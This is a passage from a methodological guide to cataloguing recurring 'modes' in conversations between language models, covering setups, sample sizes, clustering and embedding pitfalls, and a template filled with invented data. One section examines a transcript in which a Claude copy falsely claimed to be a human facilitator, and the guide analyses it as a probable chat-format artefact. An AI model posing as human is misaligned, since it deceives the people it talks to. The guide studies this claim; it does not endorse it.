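A loop can also form between models from different companies. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo with Llama 2 13B, both base models without system prompts. Each model received only the other's latest output and continued it, for 25 turns of two replies each. Each of the 50 conversations started from a different sentence, with ten sentences each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list that GPT-4o had generated.

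The researchers judged from reading them that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a list of local places the writer likes to go, such as the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. These loops generally lasted until the end of the run. The other 15 conversations did not converge, though some switched abruptly to computer code or columns of numbers.

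Maiti and colleagues also built an automatic detector, which marks a conversation as converged when the distance between neighbouring outputs stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Embedding distance gave the clearest signal. They chose the cutoffs by comparing them with runs they had already labelled by hand, so the detector is convenient but does not independently confirm the 35.

Repetition passes the test of topic independence here, since it followed sentences from all five sources. Whether it counts as *one* mode depends on the description. "Repeats a short phrase" recurred in 70 per cent of conversations, but a catalogue that listed each repeated phrase separately might show hardly any recurrence, because each opening ran only once. The setup may also have encouraged the loops, since each output stopped after 50 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and neither model's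 input showed that the exchange had been repeating itself for ten turns. The researchers didn't pair either model with itself, so it's unclear whether the loops needed two different models.

### Agreement between copies of one model

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of moving from one mode to another, which none of these studies did. It used a simple pair of modes, agreement and disagreement, and tested three open-weight models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. In each conversation, two copies of the same model discussed a choice with no correct answer, such as whether a manager should put a company's goal ahead of avoiding harm to others. System prompts gave the copies opposing personas. At the end of each of ten rounds, both copies chose option A or B, and the software removed these choices from the text sent to the other copy. The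 scenarios came from five sets, with up to 300 from each set for each model, and the analysis kept only the conversations that began in disagreement.

Simhi and colleagues counted how often a disagreeing pair agreed in the next round (call this rate b) and how often an agreeing pair disagreed in the next round (rate a). For a two-state chain that starts in disagreement, the expected share of pairs in agreement after t rounds is

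b/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t)

The first factor is the long-run share, and the second describes how the share approaches that level. For example, if b were 0.15 and a were 0.05, half the pairs would agree after five rounds, 67 per cent after ten, and 75 per cent in the long run. Ten rounds would again be too few to reach the final level, but researchers could use the formula to estimate it from the two rates.

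On average, the predicted curve missed the observed share of agreement by about 7 percentage points. A constant share missed by 12, and a chain that also used the round before last missed by 6. The present state alone could therefore predict most of what the longer memory could. This is encouraging for describing modes with a table of transition rates, but the test is fairly easy because agreement rose over the rounds, and a flat line is bound to fit a rising curve badly.

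The models always produced their most probable token, so repeating a conversation should give the same transcript. The randomness in this chain therefore comes from the variety of scenarios, not from sampling. A rate of 0.15 would mean that 15 per cent of the rounds spent in disagreement, across many different scenarios, led to agreement. It would not mean that a particular pair has a 15 per cent chance of agreeing in the next round. If some pairs give way quickly and others never do, the pooled rate is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

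Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read agreement from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Within a single conversation, the classifier's score changed direction in more than half of the rounds, even though the stated choices seldom changed. But when averaged over many conversations, the score followed the predicted agreement curve in most combinations of model and scenario set, and the fit was clearly worse when they trained the classifier on shuffled labels. After a copy switched to its partner's choice, its activations took further rounds to resemble those of pairs that had agreed from the start, and it used more hedging phrases than in other rounds.

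## Choosing conversation setups and the number of runs

Once researchers have settled their criteria, they choose who or what writes the other side of the conversation. This choice limits which modes can appear. For example, a farewell loop can occur only if the partner keeps answering.

### Seven setups

| Setup | What drives the conversation | What researchers can learn | What they can't learn |
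|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interaction | Two copies of one model answer each other after a seed prompt | The model's own tendencies, with little outside material to mask them | Whether a person's messages would interrupt the mode |
| Mixed pairing | Two different models answer each other | Whether one model's mode takes over, or a new one forms | Which model a mode comes from, unless each has also run with its own copy |
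| One model playing a user | A model with instructions to write like a person brings requests and changes of subject | Whether the mode survives new requests, in large numbers of runs | How real people would react |
| Agent without a task | Software keeps calling the model and returns the results of its searches, code or file edits | What the model starts doing when nobody has set a goal, and whether it stops | How it behaves when it has a goal |
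| Group forum | Several agents read and answer shared threads | Whether a mode spreads between agents | Which agent began it, or how far the forum's ranking rules favoured it |
| Replayed human conversations | Recorded messages from real people arrive in their original order | Whether real human wording leads to the mode | How those people would have answered the new replies |
| Ordinary tasks | A user wants something done | How often the mode appears in normal use | Slow modes, since most tasks end early |

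Self-interaction is the usual starting point because it takes little effort and nearly every word comes from the model under study. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a program of about 300 lines that passes messages between two Claude instances. Researchers can copy Anthropic's format of 200 conversations of 30 turns to make their results easier to compare with the published ones. They may have to run such conversations themselves for newer models, since Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on self-interaction.

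A mode that appears when two different models talk could come from either model or from the combination, so Ko and Geiping also ran a baseline in which each model debated itself under the same rules. But pairing different models doesn't guarantee variety. In an example from *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 start with the nature of consciousness and escalate into increasingly ornate talk of "cosmic comedy".

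The weak point of a model playing a user is realism. Anthropic tested how well models can imitate people, using transcripts from its programming tool Claude Code. A model rewrote the human messages from short summaries and a description of the person, and the same model then judged which of two transcripts contained the real human. More capable models were better at detecting imitations, and this skill improved faster than their ability to produce them. A strong model might therefore respond to a simulated user as it would to another AI. However, the judges knew that one transcript in each pair was fake, whereas a model in an ordinary conversation gets no such hint. Researchers can make the imitation more convincing by adding typos, long file paths and unexplained commands, which are typical of real users.

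A much simpler simulated user sends the same message every time. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview this way, sending it only the word "hi". Since the user's messages never change, any new direction has to come from the model. After about seven confused turns, it typically settled on an activity, such as a serial story or number trivia, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

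Replayed conversations use real human wording, but a recorded user can't react. If the original person wrote "yes, the second one" and the new reply offers only one option, the message no longer makes sense, and the confusion could look like a mode. Researchers can limit this by replaying only the opening and then switching to a live partner. The opening may also explain the result. According to Ko and Geiping, Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3 that could be predicted from the input conversations. Such clusters could reflect the topics of the inputs, so researchers still need to test whether they are independent of topic.

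On forums where agents vote on posts, they can hide nonsense by voting it down, so repetitive modes may seem rarer than they are. Running an agent without a task is closer to self-interaction, but a search result or an error message can still bring in material that neither the model nor the researcher wrote.

### Choices that can create or hide a mode

The wording of the seed prompt can suggest a mood even when it doesn't name a topic. The February 2026 forum post that described GPT 5.2's "Growth Contract" used five seeds, all offers of freedom, such as "This is an open-ended space. Go wherever feels right." One reader found them "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested a clinical alternative, telling the models that this was a test of what they generate in a loop. The author shared some of the concern but replied that a seed about climbing had led GPT 5.2 to a similar pattern. Anthropic used many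 phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", which protects against a quirk of one phrase, but they all still invite the model to do as it likes. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* used only "Hello there." as its seed, and those conversations also converged on a few patterns that were hard to break. So it is worth using different kinds of seed, such as an invitation, a greeting, a topic and a small job.

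System prompts can influence a conversation more strongly. Ko and Geiping told their debaters that they were in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and should take the floor and present their own opinion if the other speaker had not finished a thought. These instructions discourage silence and long goodbyes, so if such modes did not appear in the debates, that would be weak evidence that the models lack them. When both copies receive the February post's standard prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", neither has anything to ask for. In the Growth Contract exchange, each copy of GPT 5.2 asked the other for details of a job that neither had.

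It also matters whether the context identifies the partner as an AI. One of Anthropic's Mythos Preview conversations opens with a remark that two AI models seem to be talking to each other, followed by a question about the other's experience. Half of this model's conversations centred on uncertainty, most commonly about its own experiences. This may be a lasting interest of the model, or an obvious subject for any AI that learns it is talking to another. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same seeds with and without telling the model that its partner is an AI.

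Temperature affects how easily a conversation leaves a mode, as in the toy model of Zekri and colleagues. Repeated runs from the same seed add nothing if the software always picks the most probable token. Context length can change the effect of temperature. A commenter on the February post fed the output of SmolLM-135M back into itself at a temperature of 0.5. With a context of 64 tokens, the text kept escaping from repetition over 100,000 tokens. With 256 tokens, it collapsed into near-total repetition within 15,000 tokens and never recovered. These are one person's unreviewed runs on a very small model, but they are a good reason to record both temperature and context length.

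If the turn limit is too low, a study can miss how a conversation ends. If Anthropic had stopped the "hi" conversations at turn 30, it would have recorded a storytelling mode and missed the final emoji. Limits should also be equal across models. Ko and Geiping ran most models for 20 turns but Claude Opus 4.5 for only 10, because of its cost. Opus 4.5's final replies varied more from topic to topic than any other model's. This may be a trait of the model, or its conversations may not have had time to settle. Studies also count turns differently. Maiti and colleagues counted two replies as one turn, so the number of messages is a safer unit.

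The bliss state largely disappeared from Claude Opus 4's free conversations when the model was allowed to stop. When a model can't end a conversation, it can start talking about being unable to leave. Anthropic reports that 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't conclude. In one, an instance promises to let any further symbol be the last word, its partner thanks it at length, and a turtle emoji follows. A researcher who saw only these runs might conclude that the model has trouble ending conversations, when the software had given it no way to end them.

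### The "secretly human" transcript

A public disagreement over one Claude Opus 4.5 transcript from the February post shows how hard it can be to separate a mode from its setup. Late in a 30-turn conversation between two copies of the model, one copy declared the conversation finished and claimed to have been a human facilitator throughout. If this happened regularly, it would be a remarkable mode, and a worrying one because the model is not supposed to pose as human.

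wyatt_walls, a commenter on the post, noticed that the reply began with the word "Human" and a colon. Chat software joins a conversation into one long text and puts a label before each message to mark its writer. As the commenter understood it, this was the label for the user in Anthropic's format. Once a model has written the user's label, the most likely continuation is something a user would write, and users are normally people. The commenter suggested that the preceding text, "complete", had confused the model into continuing the document instead of answering as the assistant. The other copy then responded to the claim and ended with a question, so the conversation would probably have gone on if it had not reached its turn limit.

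wyatt_walls also questioned the system prompt. The post gave it as "You are a helpful assistant", yet both copies seemed to know immediately that they were two AI instances. The commenter suspected that the run had used another prompt, which was still in the published code but switched off. The author's reply did not address this point. It matters because, in the commenter's experience, Claude models without such a prompt often struggle to accept that their partner is another Claude.

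The author found the label explanation plausible and said that the claim had appeared only once, in a small number of runs. The author had also given the model the same conversation and asked whether it had been a human all along. The model answered yes, but it answered "Claude" when the author demanded a direct choice between human and Claude. The first answer is weak evidence of a mode, because the transcript already contained the claim and the question was leading.

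The claim appeared only once, so it doesn't meet the criterion of recurrence. Researchers could test it better by going back to the message just before it and generating 100 new replies. If the claim appeared only in replies that opened with the label, the chat format would be the likely cause, and researchers could block the label to see whether the claim disappeared. Both tests require the exact text the model received, including the system prompt and every label, so researchers should save it for every run.

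### How many runs to collect

Suppose a mode appears in a fraction *p* of runs. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, researchers need this probability to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Frequency of the mode | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 5 runs all miss it | Chance that 200 runs all miss it |
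|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% | practically zero |
| 20% | 14 | 33% | practically zero |
| 10% | 29 | 59% | practically zero |
| 5% | 59 | 77% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | 13% |

The February post's main comparison used five runs per model, one for each seed. That is enough to find a mode that dominates a model's conversations, but about a third of the time it would miss a mode that appears in 20 per cent of them. Two models with the same modes could therefore easily seem to have different ones. When a mode appears in one of five runs, the result is compatible with any frequency from about 0.5 to 72 per cent, using a standard 95 per cent interval.

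The same formula gives an upper limit on a mode's frequency when the mode never appears. For 200 runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5 per cent, because a mode with that frequency would be absent from all 200 runs 5 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. Anthropic found no bliss endings in 200 conversations for each model from the 4.5 generation onwards, so the frequency for each of those models is probably below 1.5 per cent in that setup. A service with a million similar conversations could still produce up to 15,000 bliss endings.

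A mode must appear at least twice to count as recurrent, and if its frequency is 5 per cent, researchers need 93 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it twice. Measuring a mode's frequency takes more runs. The 32 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 runs, but the margin would be about 20 points with 20 runs. If a mode's true frequency is 30 per cent in one setup and 50 per cent in another, researchers need a little over 90 runs in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

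### Why turns are not separate samples

The 6,000 turns in two hundred 30-turn conversations are not independent observations, because each reply depends on those before it. Once a conversation enters a farewell loop, the next 20 farewells add little evidence about how often other conversations will do so. In an extreme case, most of the spiral emoji in Claude Opus 4's word counts came from a single conversation.

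By a standard formula, *m* turns from the same run are equivalent to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent turns for estimating an average, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 turns are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Treating all 30 as independent would make the reported margin of error about four times too small. More turns help researchers study dwell time and late changes, but estimating how common a mode is requires more runs.

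For the same reason, researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations. Ko and Geiping did something similar for their mixed pairings. For each pair of models, they drew topics at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much it varied. They kept all the turns on a topic together, which prevented long debates from making the results look more precise than they were. However, resampling more times doesn't increase the sample beyond 20 topics.

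Whole runs can also be less independent than they seem. A hundred runs from one seed can give a precise frequency for that seed without showing how the model would behave with another. Conversations that branch from a shared opening, such as the 100 replies in the proposed label test, show only what tends to happen after that opening.

### A small factorial design

In a factorial design, researchers run every combination of the factors they want to study. A modest version could use two models, A and B, in three setups with four seeds:

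- The setups are self-interaction with no way to stop, self-interaction with permission to stop, and a conversation in which one copy plays a user and neither can stop.
- The seeds are an invitation to talk freely, a plain greeting, a request to discuss climbing, and a request to plan a village fair.

This gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations. With 15 runs of each, there are 360 runs in total, or 60 for each model in each setup. Sixty runs are just enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mode at least once if its frequency averages 5 per cent across the seeds. The copy under study should have the same system prompt throughout, apart from a sentence on how to stop, and the prompt should not identify the partner. Temperature, context length and the maximum number of messages should also stay the same.

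| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one combination | How much do results vary by chance? |
| Different seeds, same model and setup | Does the mode depend on the opening? |
| Self-interaction with and without permission to stop | Does the mode appear only because the conversation has to continue? |
| Self-interaction and a copy playing a user, neither able to stop | Does a partner with requests of its own prevent the mode? |
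| Models A and B, same setup and seeds | Does the mode belong to one model, or does the setup produce it in both? |
| The effect of permission to stop in A and in B | Does the same change of setup affect the two models differently? |

Suppose a farewell loop appears in 60 per cent of model A's self-interactions without permission to stop and 5 per cent with it, while for model B it appears in 20 and 15 per cent. Permission to stop reduces the frequency by 55 points in A and 5 points in B, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. Forced continuation therefore causes most of the loops in A. The small reduction in B could be chance, so B may produce the loop even when it is allowed to stop. Testing only model A would have missed this difference.

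It is best to add mixed pairings of A and B after the self-interaction runs, with the same seeds and 60 more runs, because the self-interaction results then provide a baseline for each model. Researchers should also leave some runs unread until they have named and defined their modes. The first batch will tend to overstate the frequency of any pattern chosen because it was unusually common there, and the unread runs can give a fairer count.

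## Sorting transcripts into a catalogue of modes

Someone who reads 360 transcripts will notice patterns, but may remember the strangest transcripts best and interpret the rest to match. Software can group transcripts by a rule that other people can apply too. Usually, the researcher cuts the transcripts into units, embeds them, removes the effect of topic, reduces the number of dimensions, clusters the results, and only then reads and names the groups. The choices made at each step can create a group or hide one.

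### Choosing the unit

The unit to be sorted can be a single reply, a window of several consecutive messages, or a whole run. A single reply shows where a mode begins but is often ambiguous, since "Thank you, that was lovely" could close a useful conversation or be the thirtieth farewell in a row. Using whole runs gives every conversation equal weight but hides changes within it. If a conversation contains 20 messages of philosophy and 20 of near-silence, its average may resemble neither. Windows of five to ten messages are a reasonable compromise for finding modes. Researchers can then use single replies to mark where each occurrence of a mode starts and ends.

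Splitting transcripts into windows can make a mode seem better supported than it is. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) clustered windows of ten rounds, with 100 windows from each of three runs per model family. The clusters mostly separated one run from another and did not correspond to stages shared by all the conversations. Researchers should therefore count the runs in each cluster as well as the windows.

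A unit can also vary in length. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to divide what therapy patients said into lasting emotional states. Its instructions were to start a new state only when a clinician would need to change approach, and to use at most eight labels. A similar rule for starting new modes in language models would keep a change of subject from splitting one mode in two. The cap on labels is riskier because it partly decides the number of modes in advance.

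### Embedding the text and subtracting the topic

Many embedding models process only the first few hundred tokens of a text, so a goodbye at the end of a long message may not affect the embedding. They also tend to capture meaning better than form, and may give a calm sentence and the same sentence in capitals similar embeddings. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model is an easy check. Ko and Geiping did this with a model that produces 768 numbers per text instead of 384, and found the same broad pattern.

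Topic often has the strongest influence on an embedding, which is why Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic:

x = e − ē

Here e is the embedding of a reply, ē is the average embedding of all replies on the same topic, and x is what remains. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers:

| Reply | e | ē | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, farewell | (8, 3) | (8, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Climbing, planning | (8, 1) | (8, 2) | (0, −1) |
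| Village fair, farewell | (2, 5) | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Village fair, planning | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the two climbing replies are 2 units apart and the two farewells more than 6. Afterwards, the farewells coincide with each other, and so do the plans.

Subtracting the topic average separates the modes cleanly here because each topic has one farewell and one plan. If nine in ten climbing replies were farewells, the climbing average would be (8, 2.8), and a climbing farewell would move to (0, 0.2) while a village-fair farewell stayed at (0, 1). The subtraction would then remove most of the mode along with the topic. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating the average from early replies, before any mode has set in. In free conversation, the topic may also be part of the mode. For example, subtracting an average for "consciousness" from Claude Opus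 4's conversations would remove some of what distinguishes the bliss state.

Subtracting the topic also affects later tests. Ko and Geiping used the silhouette score to check whether final replies grouped by model or by topic. The score compares a reply's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is near 1 when the reply is much closer to its own group, 0 when it is on a border, and negative when it is closer to another group. The average was 0.066 by model and −0.032 by topic. The low topic score is only weak evidence that replies don't group by topic, since the subtraction had already removed most of what could have grouped them that way. The model score is more informative. It is small, but randomly shuffling the model labels rarely if ever produced one as high.

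### Reducing the number of dimensions

Distances become less useful in hundreds of dimensions, where most texts can seem about equally far apart. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used PCA to reduce a model's activations from 2,880 numbers per sentence to 100, which kept about 78 per cent of the variation. The step is the same for text embeddings.

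Reducing the data to two dimensions for a plot loses much more, and can reverse a finding. In Ko and Geiping's full embeddings, Gemini Flash's replies on different topics became more alike, and their spread fell to 60 per cent of its first-turn level by the final turn. In two dimensions, the spread of the same replies rose to nearly six times its first-turn level. Claude Haiku's nearest neighbour also changed, from Gemini Flash to Claude Opus. Ko and Geiping used the full embeddings for their main measurements, but calculated the silhouette scores in two dimensions.

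Another common method, UMAP, is designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours and is less faithful to longer distances. Its plots often show clear islands, but the gaps between them can mislead. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) describes UMAP as exaggerating long distances, and *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, lists possible problems with fewer than 500 samples. For *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), researchers took a real biological dataset and made an imitation whose points were all almost equally far apart, and UMAP produced much the same plot for both.

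*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that a silhouette score calculated from the projection alone cannot reveal whether a cluster is an artefact. UMAP can also give different results when run twice with the same settings. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), clusters in a projection may not be clusters in the original data. It is therefore safer to cluster the full embeddings or a milder reduction, and to use two-dimensional plots only for illustration. Researchers can also run the whole procedure on artificial data with no clusters. If it produces equally convincing clusters there, the clusters in the real data are little evidence of distinct modes.

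### Clustering and choosing the number of clusters

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, K. The algorithm places K centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. It returns K groups even when the data contain no distinct groups. HDBSCAN finds dense regions, determines the number of clusters from the data, and labels the remaining texts as noise.

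The two methods can give very different results on the same data. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, HDBSCAN left 77.1 per cent of the sentences unassigned, while k-means sorted all of them into 12 groups. The paper used k-means for its main analysis, partly because it covered every sentence. It then compared the k-means groups with separate labels for each sentence's function. The groups matched the labels only weakly, scoring 0.131 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A catalogue of modes can leave a large share of the data unassigned, because much ordinary conversation doesn't belong to any distinctive mode.

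To choose K, researchers usually try several values and compare scores such as the silhouette. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* tried every value from 2 to 10, with 30 random starts each, and chose using the embeddings alone, which prevents researchers from picking the number that best suits the story they want to tell. But even the best K may give groups that hardly differ. In that study, the average distance between cluster centres was 0.162, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

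It also helps to set rules in advance for what counts as a mode. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) identifies attractors in sequences of model answers by how likely a sequence is to enter a group and how likely it is to stay there. Before looking at the results, the researchers required each attractor to have at least ten states and excluded any that covered 60 per cent or more of the clusters. Without the second rule, a group as broad as "talks like an assistant" could count as an attractor because it covers nearly everything.

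Measures of separation need checking too. Ko and Geiping scored each model by taking the average squared distance between its final replies and its nearest rival's, then dividing by the spread of its own replies. They treated a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and all eight models passed, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But that distance always includes the spread of the model's own replies, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two *identical* sets of replies would score exactly 2. Four models scored less than that, so the nearest rival's replies were, on average, closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own replies were. The silhouette test indicates that the models do differ, but their regions overlap considerably.

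### Reading, naming and labelling

Researchers should read a random sample from each cluster, along with some texts near its edge, because the texts nearest the centre make any cluster look more uniform than it is. They may find that the cluster consists of messages in Spanish, very short messages, or messages with bullet points. These features may be real, but they are not necessarily modes.

A mode's name should describe behaviour that a reader can check. "Repeated farewells with nothing new" is better than "reluctance to part", which assumes a motive and encourages readers to look for it. Its definition should include a clear example and a near miss, such as one goodbye after a finished task. If two readers can't reliably tell two clusters apart, the clusters should become one mode.

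Researchers then need to test the definitions on the transcripts they left unread. Two people can label a sample without seeing the model's name or each other's answers, and an LLM judge can label the rest. All three should be able to answer "none of these", or they will have to put every conversation that fits no category into the nearest one.

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overestimate a rare mode. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of farewell loops but also wrongly finds one in 5 per cent of other conversations. If 2 per cent of conversations really contain the loop, the judge will report 6.7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of its findings will be false. If researchers know both error rates from the sample that people labelled, they can correct the total:

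true share = (reported share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

This gives 2 per cent again. It doesn't show which labels were wrong, so people still need to read the positive cases before using them to measure dwell time.

### Bricknell's map of DeepSeek V3

Bricknell used much of this procedure in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, but analysed only the model's answers to a final question. He gave DeepSeek V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of chats between people and language models, because he expected long conversations to be more likely to lead the model into unusual states. The question he added at the end of each conversation began "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now". He embedded the answers, reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, and looked for clusters.

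Four ways of choosing the number of clusters all gave five, which Bricknell considered a good consensus and a tentative sign that the clusters were real. But all four used the same UMAP output, so if UMAP created or exaggerated the gaps between clusters, all four results could reflect the same artefact. He also did not subtract topics. He describes about a fifth of the conversations as nearly pornographic and links them to a "sensual / embodied" cluster. When a reader asked about another label, "non-english", he confirmed that it simply meant other languages.

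He then tried to predict the cluster of an answer from the conversation before it. He trained a simple classifier on 500 conversations, tested it on the other 500, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The average kappa was 0.505. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With five clusters of equal size, chance agreement would be 20 per cent, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean that about 60 per cent of the predictions were right. If one cluster held 60 per cent of the answers and the others 10 per cent each, chance agreement would be 40 per cent, and the same kappa would mean that about 70 per cent of the predictions were right.

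This is useful for Bricknell's purpose, which was to screen prompts by predicting the state they would produce. But it counts against using the clusters as a catalogue of modes, because a mode should be independent of topic. Some of the predictions may also have been very easy, such as predicting a non-English answer in a Portuguese conversation. Translating the non-English conversations, or leaving them out, would show how much of the kappa came from such predictions.

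The more serious objection is that the question may have produced the clusters. It asks for raw feeling and suggests "words or sounds", so it invites a certain kind of performance, which the preceding conversation influences. A reader proposed repeating the experiment with a very different question, such as "What word or image comes to mind right now, with no explanation?", and Bricknell liked the suggestion.

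To run this test, researchers would ask the model both questions after each of the same 1,000 conversations and cluster the two sets of answers separately. They would also ask the original question twice, to measure how often random sampling alone moves an answer to another cluster. If conversations that shared a cluster under the first question also shared one under the second, almost as often as in the repeat, the wording would matter little. If the second question produced very different groups, the original groups would be a product of the first question's wording. Topic could still explain a good match, since an erotic conversation could produce sensual answers to both questions. Researchers would therefore also need to make the comparison within each topic.

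The experiment also produced only one answer per conversation, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek V3 would stay in any of these states. Bricknell recognised several of the limits, called the clusters a starting point, and listed conversations written by the tested model itself among the next steps.

### Traits, compression and fixed questions

Another way to compare transcripts is to have an LLM judge score each message for chosen traits, such as agreement or flattery, as Ko and Geiping did with their debate transcripts. Trait scores are easier to interpret than distances between embeddings, but they can't reveal a mode that nobody thought to score.

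Compression is a quick test for literal repetition. Software that compresses files stores a repeated passage once and then points back to it, so the more repetitive a file is, the more it shrinks. A reader of the February 2026 forum post compressed its published transcripts and divided the original size of each file by its compressed size. Some of the results:

| Transcripts | Compression ratio |
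|---|---|
| Trinity Large with itself | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with itself | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself | 11.7 |
| GPT 5.2 with itself | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with GPT 5.2 | 3.2 |

The high ratio for Trinity Large fits the reader's impression that it often repeated itself word for word. But the ratio also depends on file length, and the files may not have been equally long. If one model repeats the same message for 5 turns and another does so for 50, the compressed files would be about the same size, so the second ratio would be roughly ten times the first even though the behaviour is the same. Formatting can also affect the ratio. Ordinary English prose typically shrinks to a third or a quarter of its size, so the ratio of 11.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, which the post describes as less prone to getting stuck, may mean that the file stores some text more than once. That would also exaggerate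 the difference between self-interaction and mixed pairings.

A fairer comparison would remove the formatting, cut each conversation to the same number of characters, and compress each one separately. It would still miss ideas repeated in different words. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar compression ratios, even though GPT 5.2 kept producing versions of the same engineering documents. Compression is therefore good for finding verbatim loops but can't distinguish most other modes.

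A third approach is to ask every model the same questions many times. *Default Identities* (Temple, 2026) reports 2,550 answers from 17 models to five philosophical questions, an average of 30 answers per question from each model. There was no system prompt or earlier conversation. The study sorts the answers into seven types:

- Denial: the model explicitly rejects having internal states.
- Selective refusal: it engages with some questions but not others.
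- Low affect: it reasons without personal commitment.
- Self-model: its answers are highly consistent across the questions.
- Alignment-absorbed: it uses ethical vocabulary as an integrated part of its answers.
- Mission-coded: it organises its answers around its company's mission.
- Warmth: it engages in varied, relational ways.

Two LLM judges from different companies scored the answers on six dimensions, and their scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.86. That is fairly good agreement, but it doesn't show that the judges would sort the answers into the same seven types. Word counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge. Grok 4.1 used none of the words "autonomy", "dignity" or "care" in 300 answers. If the answers count as independent, it probably uses these words in fewer than 1 per cent of its answers to these questions.

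The study calls its types attractors, but single answers can show only whether a type recurs, not how long a model stays in it or whether it returns after leaving. *Default Identities in Large Language Models*, a June 2026 preprint, appears to extend the work to 19 models and adds personality questions and repeated requests for a name. It also reports seven types, but this is weak confirmation if the same project devised both sets of types. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (Prestes, 2026) used a broader set of 21 introspective questions with five open-weight models and collected 1,050 answers in the main set. Fixed questions like these are easy to repeat whenever a developer releases a new version, and a changed answer can be a reason to run longer conversations. But as with Bricknell's map, the wording of the questions may determine the types.

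### What a catalogue entry should contain

A mode's name is of little use without the setup that produced it and the evidence behind each claim. The table below is a template, filled in for an imaginary model called Heron 2.1. **All the details in the example are invented.**

| Field | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the dates of the runs | Heron 2.1, 3 to 5 March |
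| Setup | Partner, prompts, sampling, context-update rule, length, and whether the model can stop | Self-interaction; no system prompt; four seeds with 50 runs each; temperature 1; full history kept; 100 messages; no way to stop |
| Entry conditions | What usually comes first, when, and after which seeds | Both copies agree that they have finished; median entry at message 44; 15 runs after a greeting, 14 after an invitation to talk freely, 9 after climbing, 8 after a village fair |
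| Signature | A rule that readers can apply, with a near miss | At least three messages in a row that say thanks or goodbye and add nothing new; a single goodbye does not count |
| Frequency | Runs with the mode, total runs, and an interval | 46 of 200 runs, or 23% (95% interval 18 to 29%) |
| Dwell time | Total time in the mode divided by the number of exits, with the rule for leaving | 1,610 messages and 23 exits, or 70 messages per visit (95% interval about 47 to 110); a visit ends after three messages in a row with new content |
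| Exits | Where conversations go next, and how many visits the limit cut short | 15 to task talk, 6 to discussion of being unable to stop, 2 unclear; 23 visits unfinished |
| Evidence for return | The disturbance, the number of returns, and a comparison | After one unrelated question, 26 of 40 loops resumed within 20 messages; after the same question in 40 ordinary conversations, 6 entered the loop |

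The interval for dwell time is wide because it depends mainly on the 23 exits, not on the 1,610 messages. In the last row, 26 of the 40 disturbed loops resumed, but only 6 of the 40 ordinary conversations entered the loop. The loop therefore counts as an attractor for this kind of disturbance, but it may not for a stronger one, such as a new task.

When a developer releases Heron 2.2, researchers should add a new entry and keep the old one, even if the farewell loop has disappeared. Without an entry such as "0 of 200 runs, so probably below 1.5 per cent in this setup", readers can't tell whether anyone looked for the mode.

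## What copies of the same model settle into

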